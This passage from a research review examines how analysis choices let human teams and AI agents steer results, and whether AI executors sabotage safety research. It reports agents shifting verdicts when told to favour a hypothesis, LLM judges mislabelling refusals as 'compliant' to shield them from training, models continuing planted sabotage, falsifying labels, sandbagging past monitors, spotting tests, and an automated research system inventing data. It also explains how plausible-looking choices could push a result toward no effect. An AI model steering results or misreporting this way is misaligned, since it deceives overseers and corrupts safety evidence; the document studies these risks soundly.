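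The figure of 216 out of 218 itself depends on analysis choices. Bryan had worked on the original study, and the paper acknowledges that its authors are not impartial. They restricted which survey days they included after finding, with an algorithm run on the same data, that the effect was weaker among people surveyed earlier. They also used one-sided tests because the original study had predicted a direction. Their simplest comparison, among people surveyed the day before the election, gave a p-value of 0.036, which a two-sided test would double to 0.072. More broadly, Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026) argue in *Big if true* that the picture of voters as easily swayed by minor stimuli is fragile.

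Two competent teams drew opposite conclusions about voters from the same dataset, and each could defend its analysis. The sceptics had reported several alternative models as robustness checks. Bryan and colleagues object that such checks cover only the variations a researcher chooses to report, and that all of the sceptics' models shared the same troublesome features.

Their paper also lists choices that a researcher can fix in advance, expecting them to make a null result more likely. These include an unnecessarily strict significance threshold, an overly cautious way of estimating standard errors, and a long list of overlapping variables. All three can look rigorous. An executor that helps write the plan could therefore steer the result before anyone records the plan, by predicting how such choices will affect it.

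### How far honest choices move real results

The 1-point shifts in the safety experiment are invented. Researchers have studied how far real choices move results by giving many independent teams the same data and question.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for the darkest-skinned players as for the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant bias against dark-skinned players and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. The teams' expertise, prior beliefs and the ratings other analysts gave their methods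 explained little of the variation in the estimates.

The full range makes the disagreement look larger than it was. The highest estimate was nearly uninformative, with a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, and 22 of the 29 estimates fell between 1.10 and 1.48. No team found a significant bias in the other direction. The disagreement about significance still matters, because someone who read only one report could have concluded either that the bias was significant or that it wasn't, depending on which team wrote it.

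Adjusting for a player's league and club would have been especially useful to an executor that wanted to find no bias in that project. The leader of one team noticed that this adjustment might explain why some teams found nothing significant. The executor could have justified it by saying that leagues may differ in how strictly referees apply the rules. However, the data recorded each player's league and club only at the time of collection, while the red cards came from whole careers. The analysts debated whether the adjustment was defensible, and the organisers let the ten teams that had used it decide whether to drop it.

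*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) found sharper disagreement. Seventy-three teams used survey data from 31 countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Teams submitted their analysis plans before running their models, and every researcher who finished became a co-author whatever the result, which removed the usual incentive to find something striking. With each team weighted equally, about a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive and the rest were not significant. The teams drew 89 overall conclusions. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with these data in 12.

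Breznau and colleagues then looked for the causes of the variation. They identified 166 features of the models and teams, and tested the 107 that at least three teams shared. The identified design decisions explained only 2.6% of the variation in the numerical results, and 95.2% remained unexplained even after they included the researchers' characteristics. This fits poorly with the simple additive model, in which a list of choices would predict the result. It also suggests that in complicated analyses of survey data, an executor may find it hard to predict which choices would steer the result. An executor with access to the results could use trial and error instead, without understanding why one specification gives a higher number than another.

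Some of this spread may come from teams answering different questions. In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objects that the project tested several hypotheses, because it provided two main measures of immigration and six measures of policy support, covering areas from pensions to housing. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) agree that researchers should specify hypotheses carefully, but say they wanted to reproduce the common situation of researchers who have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. An executor whose plan doesn't state an estimand is in the same position. Stating one narrows the executor's choices but doesn't remove them. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found that AI analysts with a fixed estimand still reached opposite conclusions.

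It is less clear whether the human teams leaned toward answers they liked. The original study found no significant link between researchers' attitudes and their results. Borjas and Breznau reanalysed the project in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* and reported that pro-immigration teams estimated more positive effects and anti-immigration teams more negative ones. A critique, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, found the link only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred specification and two close variants, and no significant link in 81 alternative specifications. If the critique is right, the evidence that bias guided the teams' open choices depends on Borjas and Breznau's own choice of specification.

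Independent analysts don't always disagree this much. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 individuals and groups analysed the same brain recordings, which were made with near-infrared light. At least 80% of the groups agreed on five of the seven hypotheses about the first dataset. An executor's room to steer a result therefore depends on the experiment as well as on the number of open choices.

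### Choosing the model that labels the data

Experiments that use a language model to label text may leave an unusual amount of room to change the result. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science datasets, such as identifying the political position expressed in a text. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models under different prompts and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion drawn from the model's labels with the one drawn from reference labels.

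They measured separately what happens by accident and what a determined person could achieve. For the accidental risk, they calculated how often a randomly chosen reasonable configuration gives the wrong conclusion. This was about 31% for the largest models and 50% for the smallest. Missed effects were more common than invented ones. For deliberate manipulation, they asked whether at least one of the tested combinations of model and prompt gives a particular wrong conclusion:

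- A false positive was possible for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect.
- Hiding the effect was possible for 98.1% of the hypotheses with a true effect.
- Reversing the effect, so that it was significant in the wrong direction, was possible for 68.3% of them.

The first two percentages fit the argument that steering toward no effect is at least as easy as steering toward an effect. The third shows that real choices can do more than obscure a difference.

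Some of the "wrong" conclusions counted in these percentages may be disagreements about borderline cases, because Baumann and colleagues treat a hypothesis as having no true effect if the reference labels give a p-value above 0.05, and a real but small effect can do that too. The risk of error was nearly 70% for p-values close to 0.05 and lower for larger effects. The models used for labelling also included very small ones, which a reviewer might reject, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. Still, accurate labelling did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. A model can label most texts correctly and still distort a comparison if it mislabels one group more often than the other.

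The imaginary safety experiment has the same weakness, because its LLM judge is a labeller and its plan leaves the choice of judge open. Careful prompt writing may not help much, since differences between prompts accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in error risk in Baumann and colleagues' study. Human labels did more to prevent false positives. Using just 100 human labels and no model labels kept the false-positive rate to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. Corrections brought the rate down to the normal level, but they increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. An executor could therefore make an effect more likely to be missed by choosing a correction that reviewers would see as good practice.

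## What AI analysts do when given a direction and a free choice of method

Studies of human teams can't assign beliefs to researchers, and they usually cover only the analysis that each team submits. With AI agents, an experimenter can run the same agent dozens of times on the same data, assign it different beliefs by changing a few lines of its instructions, and record every model it fits. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly with social science data.

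### How much agents vary without a direction

AI agents reach different results even when nobody pushes them toward a particular one. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the same stock market data and the same six hypotheses about how trading had changed between 2015 and 2024. The agents' results varied considerably, and so did their choice of measures. For example, some measured trading volume in dollars and others in shares.

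In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the immigration question that Breznau and colleagues had given to 73 human teams. Each agent analysed the data 20 times under neutral instructions. Claude Code fitted about 53 models per run and Codex about 18, while a random sample of 20 human teams fitted about 16 each. In all three groups, most estimates were not significant. Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in two of its 20 runs and Codex in three, close to the rate among human teams (eight of 72).

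Alizadeh and colleagues also tested how far a written method determines a result by asking the agents to reproduce 72 estimates from an earlier paper on the same question. Working from a description of the method, Claude Code got the direction and significance right for 69% of the estimates and Codex for 78%, but they almost never matched the exact numbers. When given the original code, both agents matched every number. The published description left out several details, such as how to treat people who didn't report their income. The agents filled these gaps in different ways, which changed the sample by up to 1,000 people.

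### Agents told to look for support

Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand and varied what they told the agent about the hypothesis. Their 4,946 runs covered three datasets, four language models and five personas (descriptions of the analyst's role and attitude). One persona was neutral, one considered the hypothesis implausible and one considered it plausible. The other two were told to look for specifications that supported the hypothesis, one of them in much stronger terms. Each agent chose how to clean the data, what to adjust for and which statistical model to use, then stated whether the data supported the hypothesis.

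The datasets were the football referee data from Silberzahn and colleagues' project, a series of American election surveys, and a randomised trial of whether AI assistance makes programmers slower. For the election surveys, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher with the most confirmation-seeking persona than with the most sceptical one. For the programming trial, the gap was 66 points. Support rose from the most sceptical persona to the most confirmation-seeking one for all four models.

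The largest gap came from a randomised trial, even though randomisation makes the groups comparable on average and so reduces the need to adjust for differences between them. The agents still had to decide how to model differences between programmers, what to do with times of zero and which variables to include. Experiments on AI models are usually controlled comparisons too, and they leave the same kinds of choices open.

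An AI auditor read the full transcript of every run, including the code and intermediate results, and rejected about a third of the runs. It rejected 53% and 57% of the runs with the two confirmation-seeking personas, compared with 21–23% for the others. It flagged specification searching and overstated findings far more often in the confirmation-seeking runs. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas but didn't close it, so the persona influenced conclusions even among analyses the auditor considered sound.

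The auditor also didn't consistently catch a more basic error. In fewer than 1% of runs, the agent confused the direction of the effect and reported support when the estimate pointed the other way, or the reverse. Bertran and colleagues corrected these errors with a simple rule that compared the sign of the estimate with the prediction.

Attitude alone had little influence. Whether a persona considered the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference to how often it supported the hypothesis. In the referee data and the programming trial, both attitudes also produced p-values distributed much like the neutral persona's.

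Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) studied 640 sessions with Claude and Codex in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* P-hacking means searching for an analysis that gives a significant p-value. According to Miao and colleagues, this study and the one by Bertran and colleagues show that explicit prompting can get agents to inflate estimates, while suggesting a direction produces modest shifts.

### Agents given only a belief

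Miao and colleagues reached a different conclusion about beliefs. They gave each agent a short paragraph describing its view of the question and told it to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for any particular result. The four questions concerned immigration and support for the welfare state, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. They assigned 20 agents to each of two opposing beliefs on each question, which produced 160 reports.

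Each agent worked in ten rounds. In each round, it fitted ten specifications, looked at the results and decided what to try next. After the last round, it chose one of its 100 specifications as its main finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so all 160 runs would have cost about $270.

On all four questions, the agents wrote reports that leaned toward the beliefs they had been given. On the immigration question, human teams with opposing views had differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points in their estimates of how much welfare support changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one point. The agents differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. Critics of Borjas and Breznau dispute whether ideology caused the human gap, so it is an uncertain benchmark. The agents' gap is easier to interpret because the experimenters assigned the beliefs and held everything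 else constant.

The average z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) differed by 5.7 between agents with opposing beliefs, about nine times the corresponding gap between human teams. The agents' estimates were closer together than the human teams' estimates, so the larger gap in significance suggests that the agents chose specifications with much smaller standard errors.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real relationship with welfare support. Agents with opposing beliefs still differed by 0.8 points, so they must have reached opposing answers by fitting chance patterns in different ways.

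In the first round of the logs, agents with opposing beliefs obtained nearly the same average results on all four questions. Their results diverged over the following rounds as they explored different specifications, and diverged further when they selected one to report. For example, agents that favoured immigration were more likely to measure the flow of new migrants, which tended to give positive results, while agents that opposed it were more likely to measure the total number of foreign-born residents, which tended to give negative results.

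An executor that knew such patterns could steer a result without trying the alternatives first. Miao and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict from a specification whether its estimate would be positive. Given one positive and one negative specification, the model scored the positive one higher 92% of the time. That figure may be too high, because specifications from the same run resemble each other and could appear in both the training and test data. Alizadeh and colleagues found that fifteen influential choices explained 22% of the variation among the estimates within a Codex run, but only about 1% within a Claude Code run. How well the choices predict an estimate evidently depends on which specifications an agent tends to try.

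### Changing the verdict instead of the estimates

An analyst that has fitted 50 models still has to draw an overall conclusion from them. Alizadeh and colleagues call this conclusion the verdict, and they tested whether instructions affect it separately from the choice of method. Besides the neutral runs, each agent completed 20 runs after being given an anti-immigration belief and 20 after being told to favour results that fit the hypothesis. The table shows the number of runs in each group in which the agent concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy.

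| Agent | Neutral | Stated belief | Instruction to favour support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief changed some of the methods but did not detectably change either agent's average estimate. Claude Code tended to include more countries, while Codex tended to fit more elaborate models to roughly the same countries. None of these individual changes was statistically detectable, and the two agents' changes were unrelated to each other. The changes didn't follow the pattern that Borjas and Breznau reported among people with anti-immigration views.

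The explicit instruction changed Claude Code's verdicts much more than its estimates. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, while the share of estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, which could be chance. Under neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans contained an explicit rule for reaching a verdict, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. With the instruction to favour support, only eight did. At least ten of the 12 runs without a rule then supported the hypothesis, compared with two of the nine neutral runs without one.

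Three runs relaxed a rule, which was less common than leaving one out. In one of them, Claude Code decided after seeing the results that "support" was the best description because 16 of 18 main estimates pointed in the predicted direction. In another, its main specification called for a test on a combined measure, but the test was not significant, so Claude Code counted individual estimates instead.

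The rule for reaching a verdict is therefore also an open choice, and comparing estimates can fail to reveal it. Suppose the imaginary safety experiment had six measures of deception instead of one. An executor could report all six accurately and decide afterwards how many had to improve for the training to count as a success. A reader who checked only the six numbers would find no errors.

Alizadeh and colleagues used real data, for which nobody knows the right answer. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, created artificial data in which hospital mergers raised prices by a known amount. After a merger, prices rose 7–10% in three of six departments and didn't change in the others, so the average rise by the end of the period was about 4.2%. Allen and Peterson tested 14 models and varied whether the user just asked about the effect, wanted to show that prices had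 risen or wanted to show that they hadn't. Including a version with retail stores instead of hospitals, they collected 2,160 responses.

The models that were most accurate under neutral wording were often the ones that changed their answers most when the user wanted to find no rise. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects in that case, even though they could often get the answer roughly right.

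However, these results combine estimates with verdicts. When a model concluded that there was no effect, Allen and Peterson counted its estimate as zero in the averages. A model could therefore appear to have found a smaller effect when it had only described the same weak evidence differently. Also, a user who says they want to show something is arguably asking for help in showing it, as well as revealing a belief. Allen and Peterson reply that a reliable analyst should present the findings helpfully without changing them.

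### Why the studies disagree about beliefs

Bertran and colleagues found that beliefs alone make little difference, and Alizadeh and colleagues detected no effect on average estimates. Miao and colleagues, however, found that beliefs are enough to push agents toward opposing conclusions. Several differences between the studies' designs could explain the conflicting results.

| | Bertran and colleagues | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
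|---|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Fixed | Open, then fixed in a repeat | Open |
| Comparison | Opposing beliefs | Opposing beliefs | One belief and neutral |
| When the agent was told of its belief | At the start | At the start and in every round | At the start |
| Main results compared | Verdicts and p-values | One specification chosen from 100 | All estimates, and verdicts |
| Effect of belief alone | Modest | Large | None detected |

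Fixing the estimand removes some of the freedom to choose what to measure, so it may reduce the effect of a belief, but it doesn't account for the disagreement. The gap persisted when Miao and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with a fixed outcome and a fixed measure of immigration, while Alizadeh and colleagues left both open and saw no shift in the average estimate.

Differences between models don't explain it well either. Miao and colleagues mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they found a similar gap on the immigration question with Codex running GPT-5.4. Bertran and colleagues saw little effect with older Claude models and two Qwen models, while Alizadeh and colleagues saw little with the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. If model differences were the cause, susceptibility would have to rise and then fall between successive versions, which is possible but seems strained.

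Repeated feedback fits the evidence better. The first round of Miao and colleagues' experiment is most like the other two studies, because the agents had their beliefs but had not yet been through several cycles of results and revision. In that round, agents with different beliefs got nearly the same results on average. The gap appeared only as the agents looked at their results, recalled their perspective and decided what to change.

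The other studies also allowed agents to revise their work, so the opportunity to revise can't be the whole explanation. Bertran and colleagues allowed up to 250 messages per run, and Claude Code fitted dozens of models in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment. But these studies did not require ten rounds of revision with a reminder of the agent's perspective in each. When Miao and colleagues repeated their experiment, they changed the data, the agent or the estimand but kept the rounds and the reminders, so it is unclear whether the agents diverged because they kept seeing results or because they were repeatedly reminded of their perspective.

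Even a mild preference has a lot of influence when an agent chooses one result from 100. If the results were independent and normally distributed, the highest would on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the lowest about 2.5 below. Two agents could then explore in the same way and report answers about five standard deviations apart. Real specifications overlap, and the agents didn't always pick the most extreme result, so the actual effect should be smaller. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over all the models each agent fitted, so their main comparison of estimates could not detect this kind of selection.

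In Miao and colleagues' experiment, the agents' average tenth-round results had already diverged before the agents chose which result to report, so selection explains only part of the difference. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially on all four questions. Most likely, a belief has little effect on an agent's first attempt, but its effect accumulates over many rounds and the belief then influences which result the agent reports. A direct test would repeat the ten rounds without the reminders and compare the results that agents select with results drawn at random from their logs.

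With only 20 runs per condition, Claude Code's increase from two supporting verdicts to five could be due to the belief or to chance. Alizadeh and colleagues also compared one belief with neutral instructions, which would normally produce a smaller difference than comparing two opposing beliefs. Their results are compatible with a modest effect but show no sign of one as large as the gap in Miao and colleagues' final reports.

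For experiments that hand work to an AI executor, the long version of the task is more realistic. An agent that works for 20 hours will see many intermediate results and will have to decide which to report. It won't usually get reminders of an opinion every few minutes, but a preference from its training wouldn't depend on reminders.

### What reviewers could and couldn't see

Miao and colleagues had all 160 reports reviewed by an AI system from a different company than the one that produced them. It passed 137 (86%), with similar rates for both sides, so its reviews gave no sign that one belief had led to worse analyses than the other. The researchers also recruited human reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields. Three of them judged each report in a sample of 40, and at least two of the three passed 31 of the reports (78%).

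Before the review that produced these pass rates, another AI agent had checked each analysis for major errors and repaired the statistical inference where needed. The reviewers then read a structured summary of the specification, about as detailed as a typical publication, and didn't see the other 99 specifications. They decided whether the analysis contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. A report can pass that test regardless of how its author chose the specification.

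The reviewers also disagreed fairly often. The AI review matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, or 70%. Two reviewers who passed reports at random, one at a rate of 86% and the other at 78%, would agree about as often. Miao and colleagues prefer a measure of agreement that is less affected by high pass rates. On that measure, the AI and the human majority agreed moderately well, and the human reviewers agreed less with each other. A verdict on a single report is therefore a noisy judgement even of the report's quality, which is a separate question from its author's motives.

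Access to the full record helps auditors, as the high rejection rates in Bertran and colleagues' experiment show. Their auditor could see an agent trying one specification after another and compare the report with what the agent had run. But those agents had been told to search and had little reason to disguise it. An executor that could predict which choice would help it could make that choice without searching, so even auditors with the full record may fail to tell a sabotaged study from an honest one.

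A complete log would at least show where a reported result stands among the alternatives the agent tried. Miao and colleagues use such logs to calculate an m-value, the share of acceptable specifications that give a result at least as extreme as the reported one.

### Ability and motive

The experiments show that AI agents can do much of what steering requires. They can find specifications that favour a given answer, justify them in terms that experts accept and present the outcome as an ordinary analysis. Some agents can also reach the desired conclusion without changing their estimates much. They can do all of this without fabricating data or obviously departing from the task.

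However, the experiments didn't test for sabotage. Bertran and colleagues' agent looked for support because they had told it to. The agents in Miao and colleagues' experiment are closer to the biased executor, but they too may have been playing a role the experimenters gave them. Alizadeh and colleagues explicitly decline to interpret Claude Code's verdicts as deception, and suggest that the verdicts may reflect how it follows instructions or handles ambiguous evidence.

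The same caution applies to agents that did not steer results. Codex barely changed its verdicts when told to favour the hypothesis, which could mean that it resisted the instruction or followed it badly. Only resistance would be reassuring about how Codex might behave with a preference of its own.

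## Whether AI models steer results for reasons of their own

The persona experiments showed that models are able to steer results. Their propensity, meaning how often they do so when nobody has told them which result to want, can differ widely from that ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on both for one model. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to secretly underperform on tests, it got past monitors designed to catch this. Outside testers who gave it safety research without any such instruction found no sabotage.

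### Tests for unprompted sabotage

The most direct tests come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models. For *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026), the institute placed four Claude models in 297 simulated scenarios as research agents inside an AI company. The scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work threatened the tested model's continued operation. In an earlier round, Souly and colleagues had built similar scenarios from tasks that leave an executor many open choices, such as writing training data, summarising experiments and choosing a monitor.

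None of the four models sabotaged the research unprompted. An LLM judge flagged some runs, but human reviewers concluded that these flags were mistakes. The two newest models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused a safety task, whereas Souly and colleagues had seen frequent refusals from two earlier Claude models.

UK AISI also tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. A separate model wrote the beginning of a sabotage attempt, and the testers gave this to the tested model as the history of its task. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued from a history that included reasoning about sabotage, its reasoning didn't match what it told the user, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Agents in a real laboratory may well inherit each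 other's unfinished work. However, the testers don't know whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it.

The lack of unprompted sabotage is only partly reassuring, because all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when the testers asked them to. More realistic simulations may not fix this. Souly and colleagues found that models could barely distinguish ordinary coding work in their simulator from real sessions, but still identified the sabotage scenarios as tests, so the models seem to recognize the tests from the tasks themselves.

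The tests could also miss rare sabotage. A model that sabotaged 1% of such tasks would have about a 5% chance of completing 297 independent runs without sabotaging any. The grading criteria are a bigger problem for detecting steering. Souly and colleagues gave their LLM graders a description of good and poor performance in each scenario, and an executor that picked a lenient but respectable judge would have performed well by that standard. These tests are therefore better at catching shoddy work than biased choices.

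### Results on newer models

UK AISI found no unprompted research sabotage by GPT-6 Astra either, according to OpenAI. But Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated study of AI welfare, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of AI systems, and Astra falsified nothing. At the original rate, about 34 runs would have contained false labels. The explanation evidently changed the model's behaviour, though it may have worked simply by stressing accuracy.

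Apollo warns that its low rates are weak evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model mentioned being tested in 41–51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) raises a similar doubt about Claude models. In a security test, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, and the paper suggests that the newer Opus 5.5 may attack less partly because it more often suspects a test. Several models also attacked in circumstances where, when asked separately, they said that an attack would harm real people, so asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for observing its behaviour.

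The news site Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra deliberately underperforms on safety tasks it doesn't like. This is his suspicion, and no published test confirms it. The same article quotes OpenAI admitting that it would probably not catch Astra underperforming covertly.

### Judges that know what their labels are for

In the closest test of steering through an open choice, Lynch and colleagues had models judge 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses an instruction on ethical grounds. Ten of the refusals are about experiments meant to distress AI systems, and eight are about the surveillance of citizens. The judge had to say whether Claude followed the instructions of its operator, the person or business using it. The right label was "non-compliant" every time, but the question was loose enough for a judge to argue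 that a model refusing an unethical order is obeying some higher instruction.

The experiment varied what the prompt told the judge about the use of its labels:

- **Standard.** Developers will use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" as negative examples, to discourage similar behaviour in future models. An accurate label would therefore help to train refusals away.
- **Reversed.** Developers will use transcripts labelled "compliant" as negative examples, so an accurate label does refusals no harm.
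- **No stated consequence.** The prompt leaves out how developers will use the labels, but still tells the judge that it is a classifier in a training pipeline.

Each judge produced 90 outputs per condition. Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of them in the standard condition, 16.7% in the reversed condition and 27.8% with no stated consequence. Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% in the standard condition to 3.3% in the reversed one. The transcripts and the right answer were the same in all conditions, so the stated use of the labels must have caused the difference. In their reasoning, some judges acknowledged the refusal and then said they were choosing "compliant" to protect it.

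| Judge | Wrong label, standard | Wrong label, no stated consequence | No valid label, standard with tighter definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% | 75.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 25.6% | 34.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 22.2% | 47.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 38.9% | 37.8% |

Errors on this scale would ruin an experiment. If a judge mislabelled 85.6% of refusals and labelled everything else correctly, a model that refused 40% of such instructions would appear to refuse about 6%.

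Some of the errors probably had no motive. When the prompt stated no consequence, the judges' reasoning usually relied on loopholes in the question, and Lynch and colleagues saw no judge justify a wrong label by citing how it would likely be used.

They then closed the loophole with a tighter definition, under which any refusal, delay or question counts as non-compliant, however ethical the reason. In the standard condition, this cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7% of outputs. But 68 of its 90 outputs (75.6%) now contained no valid label, mostly because it refused to give one, and six of the other 22 labels were wrong. Under the same definition, Opus 4.8 gave the right label 92.2% of the time.

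A judge that refuses openly is less dangerous than one that mislabels, because the experimenter can see that a label is missing. However, excluding the unlabeled answers would bias the result if the judge mainly refuses to label one kind of answer.

Lynch and colleagues then returned to the loose question and added a third label that let the judge decline. The Claude judges mostly used it, and none of them gave the correct label. In the standard condition, Mythos Preview still chose the wrong label 4.4% of the time, Opus 4.8 16.7% and Sonnet 4.6 26.7%. With the consequence reversed, no Claude judge chose the wrong label more than 3.3% of the time. Because these judges were allowed to decline, being forced to choose between two labels can't explain all of the mislabelling.

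The effect also appeared in longer tasks. In one, an AI auditor questioned another model, wrote a report on its behaviour and ended with a label. When a "non-compliant" label would train the refusal away, Opus 4.6 mislabelled all ten runs and Sonnet 4.6 seven out of ten, while GPT-5.4 mislabelled none. When the consequence was reversed, the three auditors made no such errors in 30 runs. One of Opus 4.6's reports described the refusal accurately and then labelled the model compliant, much as Claude Code changed its verdicts on immigration more than its estimates. In another task, the prompt didn't state the consequence, but Opus 4.7 inferred it from the project's documentation and submitted false labels.

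Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about causes that Claude models often treat as morally important, and didn't look as hard for causes that might influence other developers' models. The lower rates for GPT-5.5 (11.1%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (1.1%) in the standard condition therefore don't show that these models are neutral judges in general. The comparisons within each model are sounder, because reasonable disagreement about the right label for a few transcripts wouldn't explain why the same judge changes its answer when only the consequence changes.

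A judge's "compliant" label counts as steering under the loose question, because the judge could defend it as one reading of its instructions, but under the tighter definition the label breaks those instructions. In the same report's simulated laboratory, where models could secretly tamper with a training run, Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly broke the plan in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one of 20, while ten other models never did so in 200 runs.

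### Selective reporting without hostile intent

A research system can favour flattering results just because of how its developers built it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, two open-source systems that take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. They invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that good answers couldn't come from the systems' training data.

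AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both produce several candidate studies and use an automatic scoring step to choose which to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidates, ranked from best to worst, and reversed their scores on the test data but left their other scores unchanged. Test data are meant for one final check, so a sound selection rule would ignore them and choose as before. After the reversal, AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores in 49% of trials, up from none, and Agent Laboratory did so in 10%, up from 1%. Gelman and Loken call this fishing, and it happens because the scoring step has access to the test results, even if no one intends to produce a misleading paper.

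Other choices depended on the order in which the prompt listed the options. Agent Laboratory had to pick four of 20 datasets, and when it made a choice, it took the first four on the list 82.4% of the time. It also had two equally valid measures of accuracy. With one of them listed first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, but with the other listed first, it reported both in 17 of 20. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system chose measures to make its results look better.

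They also found that AI Scientist v2 had used only part of the supplied data, or made up its own, in five of 20 runs. Its papers didn't always mention this. Three of these runs reported 100% accuracy, although the researchers had planted enough wrong labels in the supplied data to limit accuracy on it to about 70% or 80%.

NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* covers a conference talk in which Shah described such acts as unacceptable in research. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, replied that the findings were worth taking seriously and that these tools already carry warnings that they need human oversight. The headline's claim that the agents "might not be honest" goes further on intent than the experiments did. AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, which is much weaker than late-2026 models, so invented data may be less common now. But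 a better model wouldn't necessarily fix a scoring step that has access to the test results.

Reviewers would struggle to spot these problems in a finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked an LLM auditor whether projects contained particular flaws, some of which they had planted. The auditor was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when given the logs and code. Even with the logs and code, it wrongly flagged 30% of the projects that didn't have the flaw.

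### Misleading research from honest agents

Bowkis and colleagues warn that honest errors may go unnoticed because safety is hard to measure directly. Researchers can't safely release a powerful model to find out whether it will cause serious harm, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal. People make systematic mistakes in such judgements, and an agent trained on human approval can learn to make them too. Training for approval also removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

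Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the experiment to the model being tested. The result could then be worthless even if the analysis had no errors.

Shared errors are a further danger when someone combines many studies into one safety assessment. Ten papers that each suggest a model is safe may be weaker evidence than they seem, because they may all rest on the same doubtful assumption or come from copies of the same agent. Averaging ten equally precise studies reduces the typical error to 32% of a single study's if their errors are independent, but only to 74% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. In the second case, the ten studies are worth fewer than two independent ones.

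In most fields, later work exposes a mistaken result. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in AI safety, people might discover the mistake only after a company has deployed a dangerous model.

This is mainly an argument about what could happen. Human research has many of the same weaknesses, and Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how much worse AI research is. They cite evidence that current models misreport their work, including a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely said in 29% of samples that it had completed impossible coding tasks. The AI Scientist study supports part of the argument, since its two systems made consistent errors that an auditor couldn't find from the papers.

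Bowkis and colleagues look to training for a solution. Developers could train agents on easier tasks whose answers people can check and hope the skill carries over to harder ones, or they could split hard judgements into parts that people can assess. Neither method is ready, so for now someone has to check the research agents produce.

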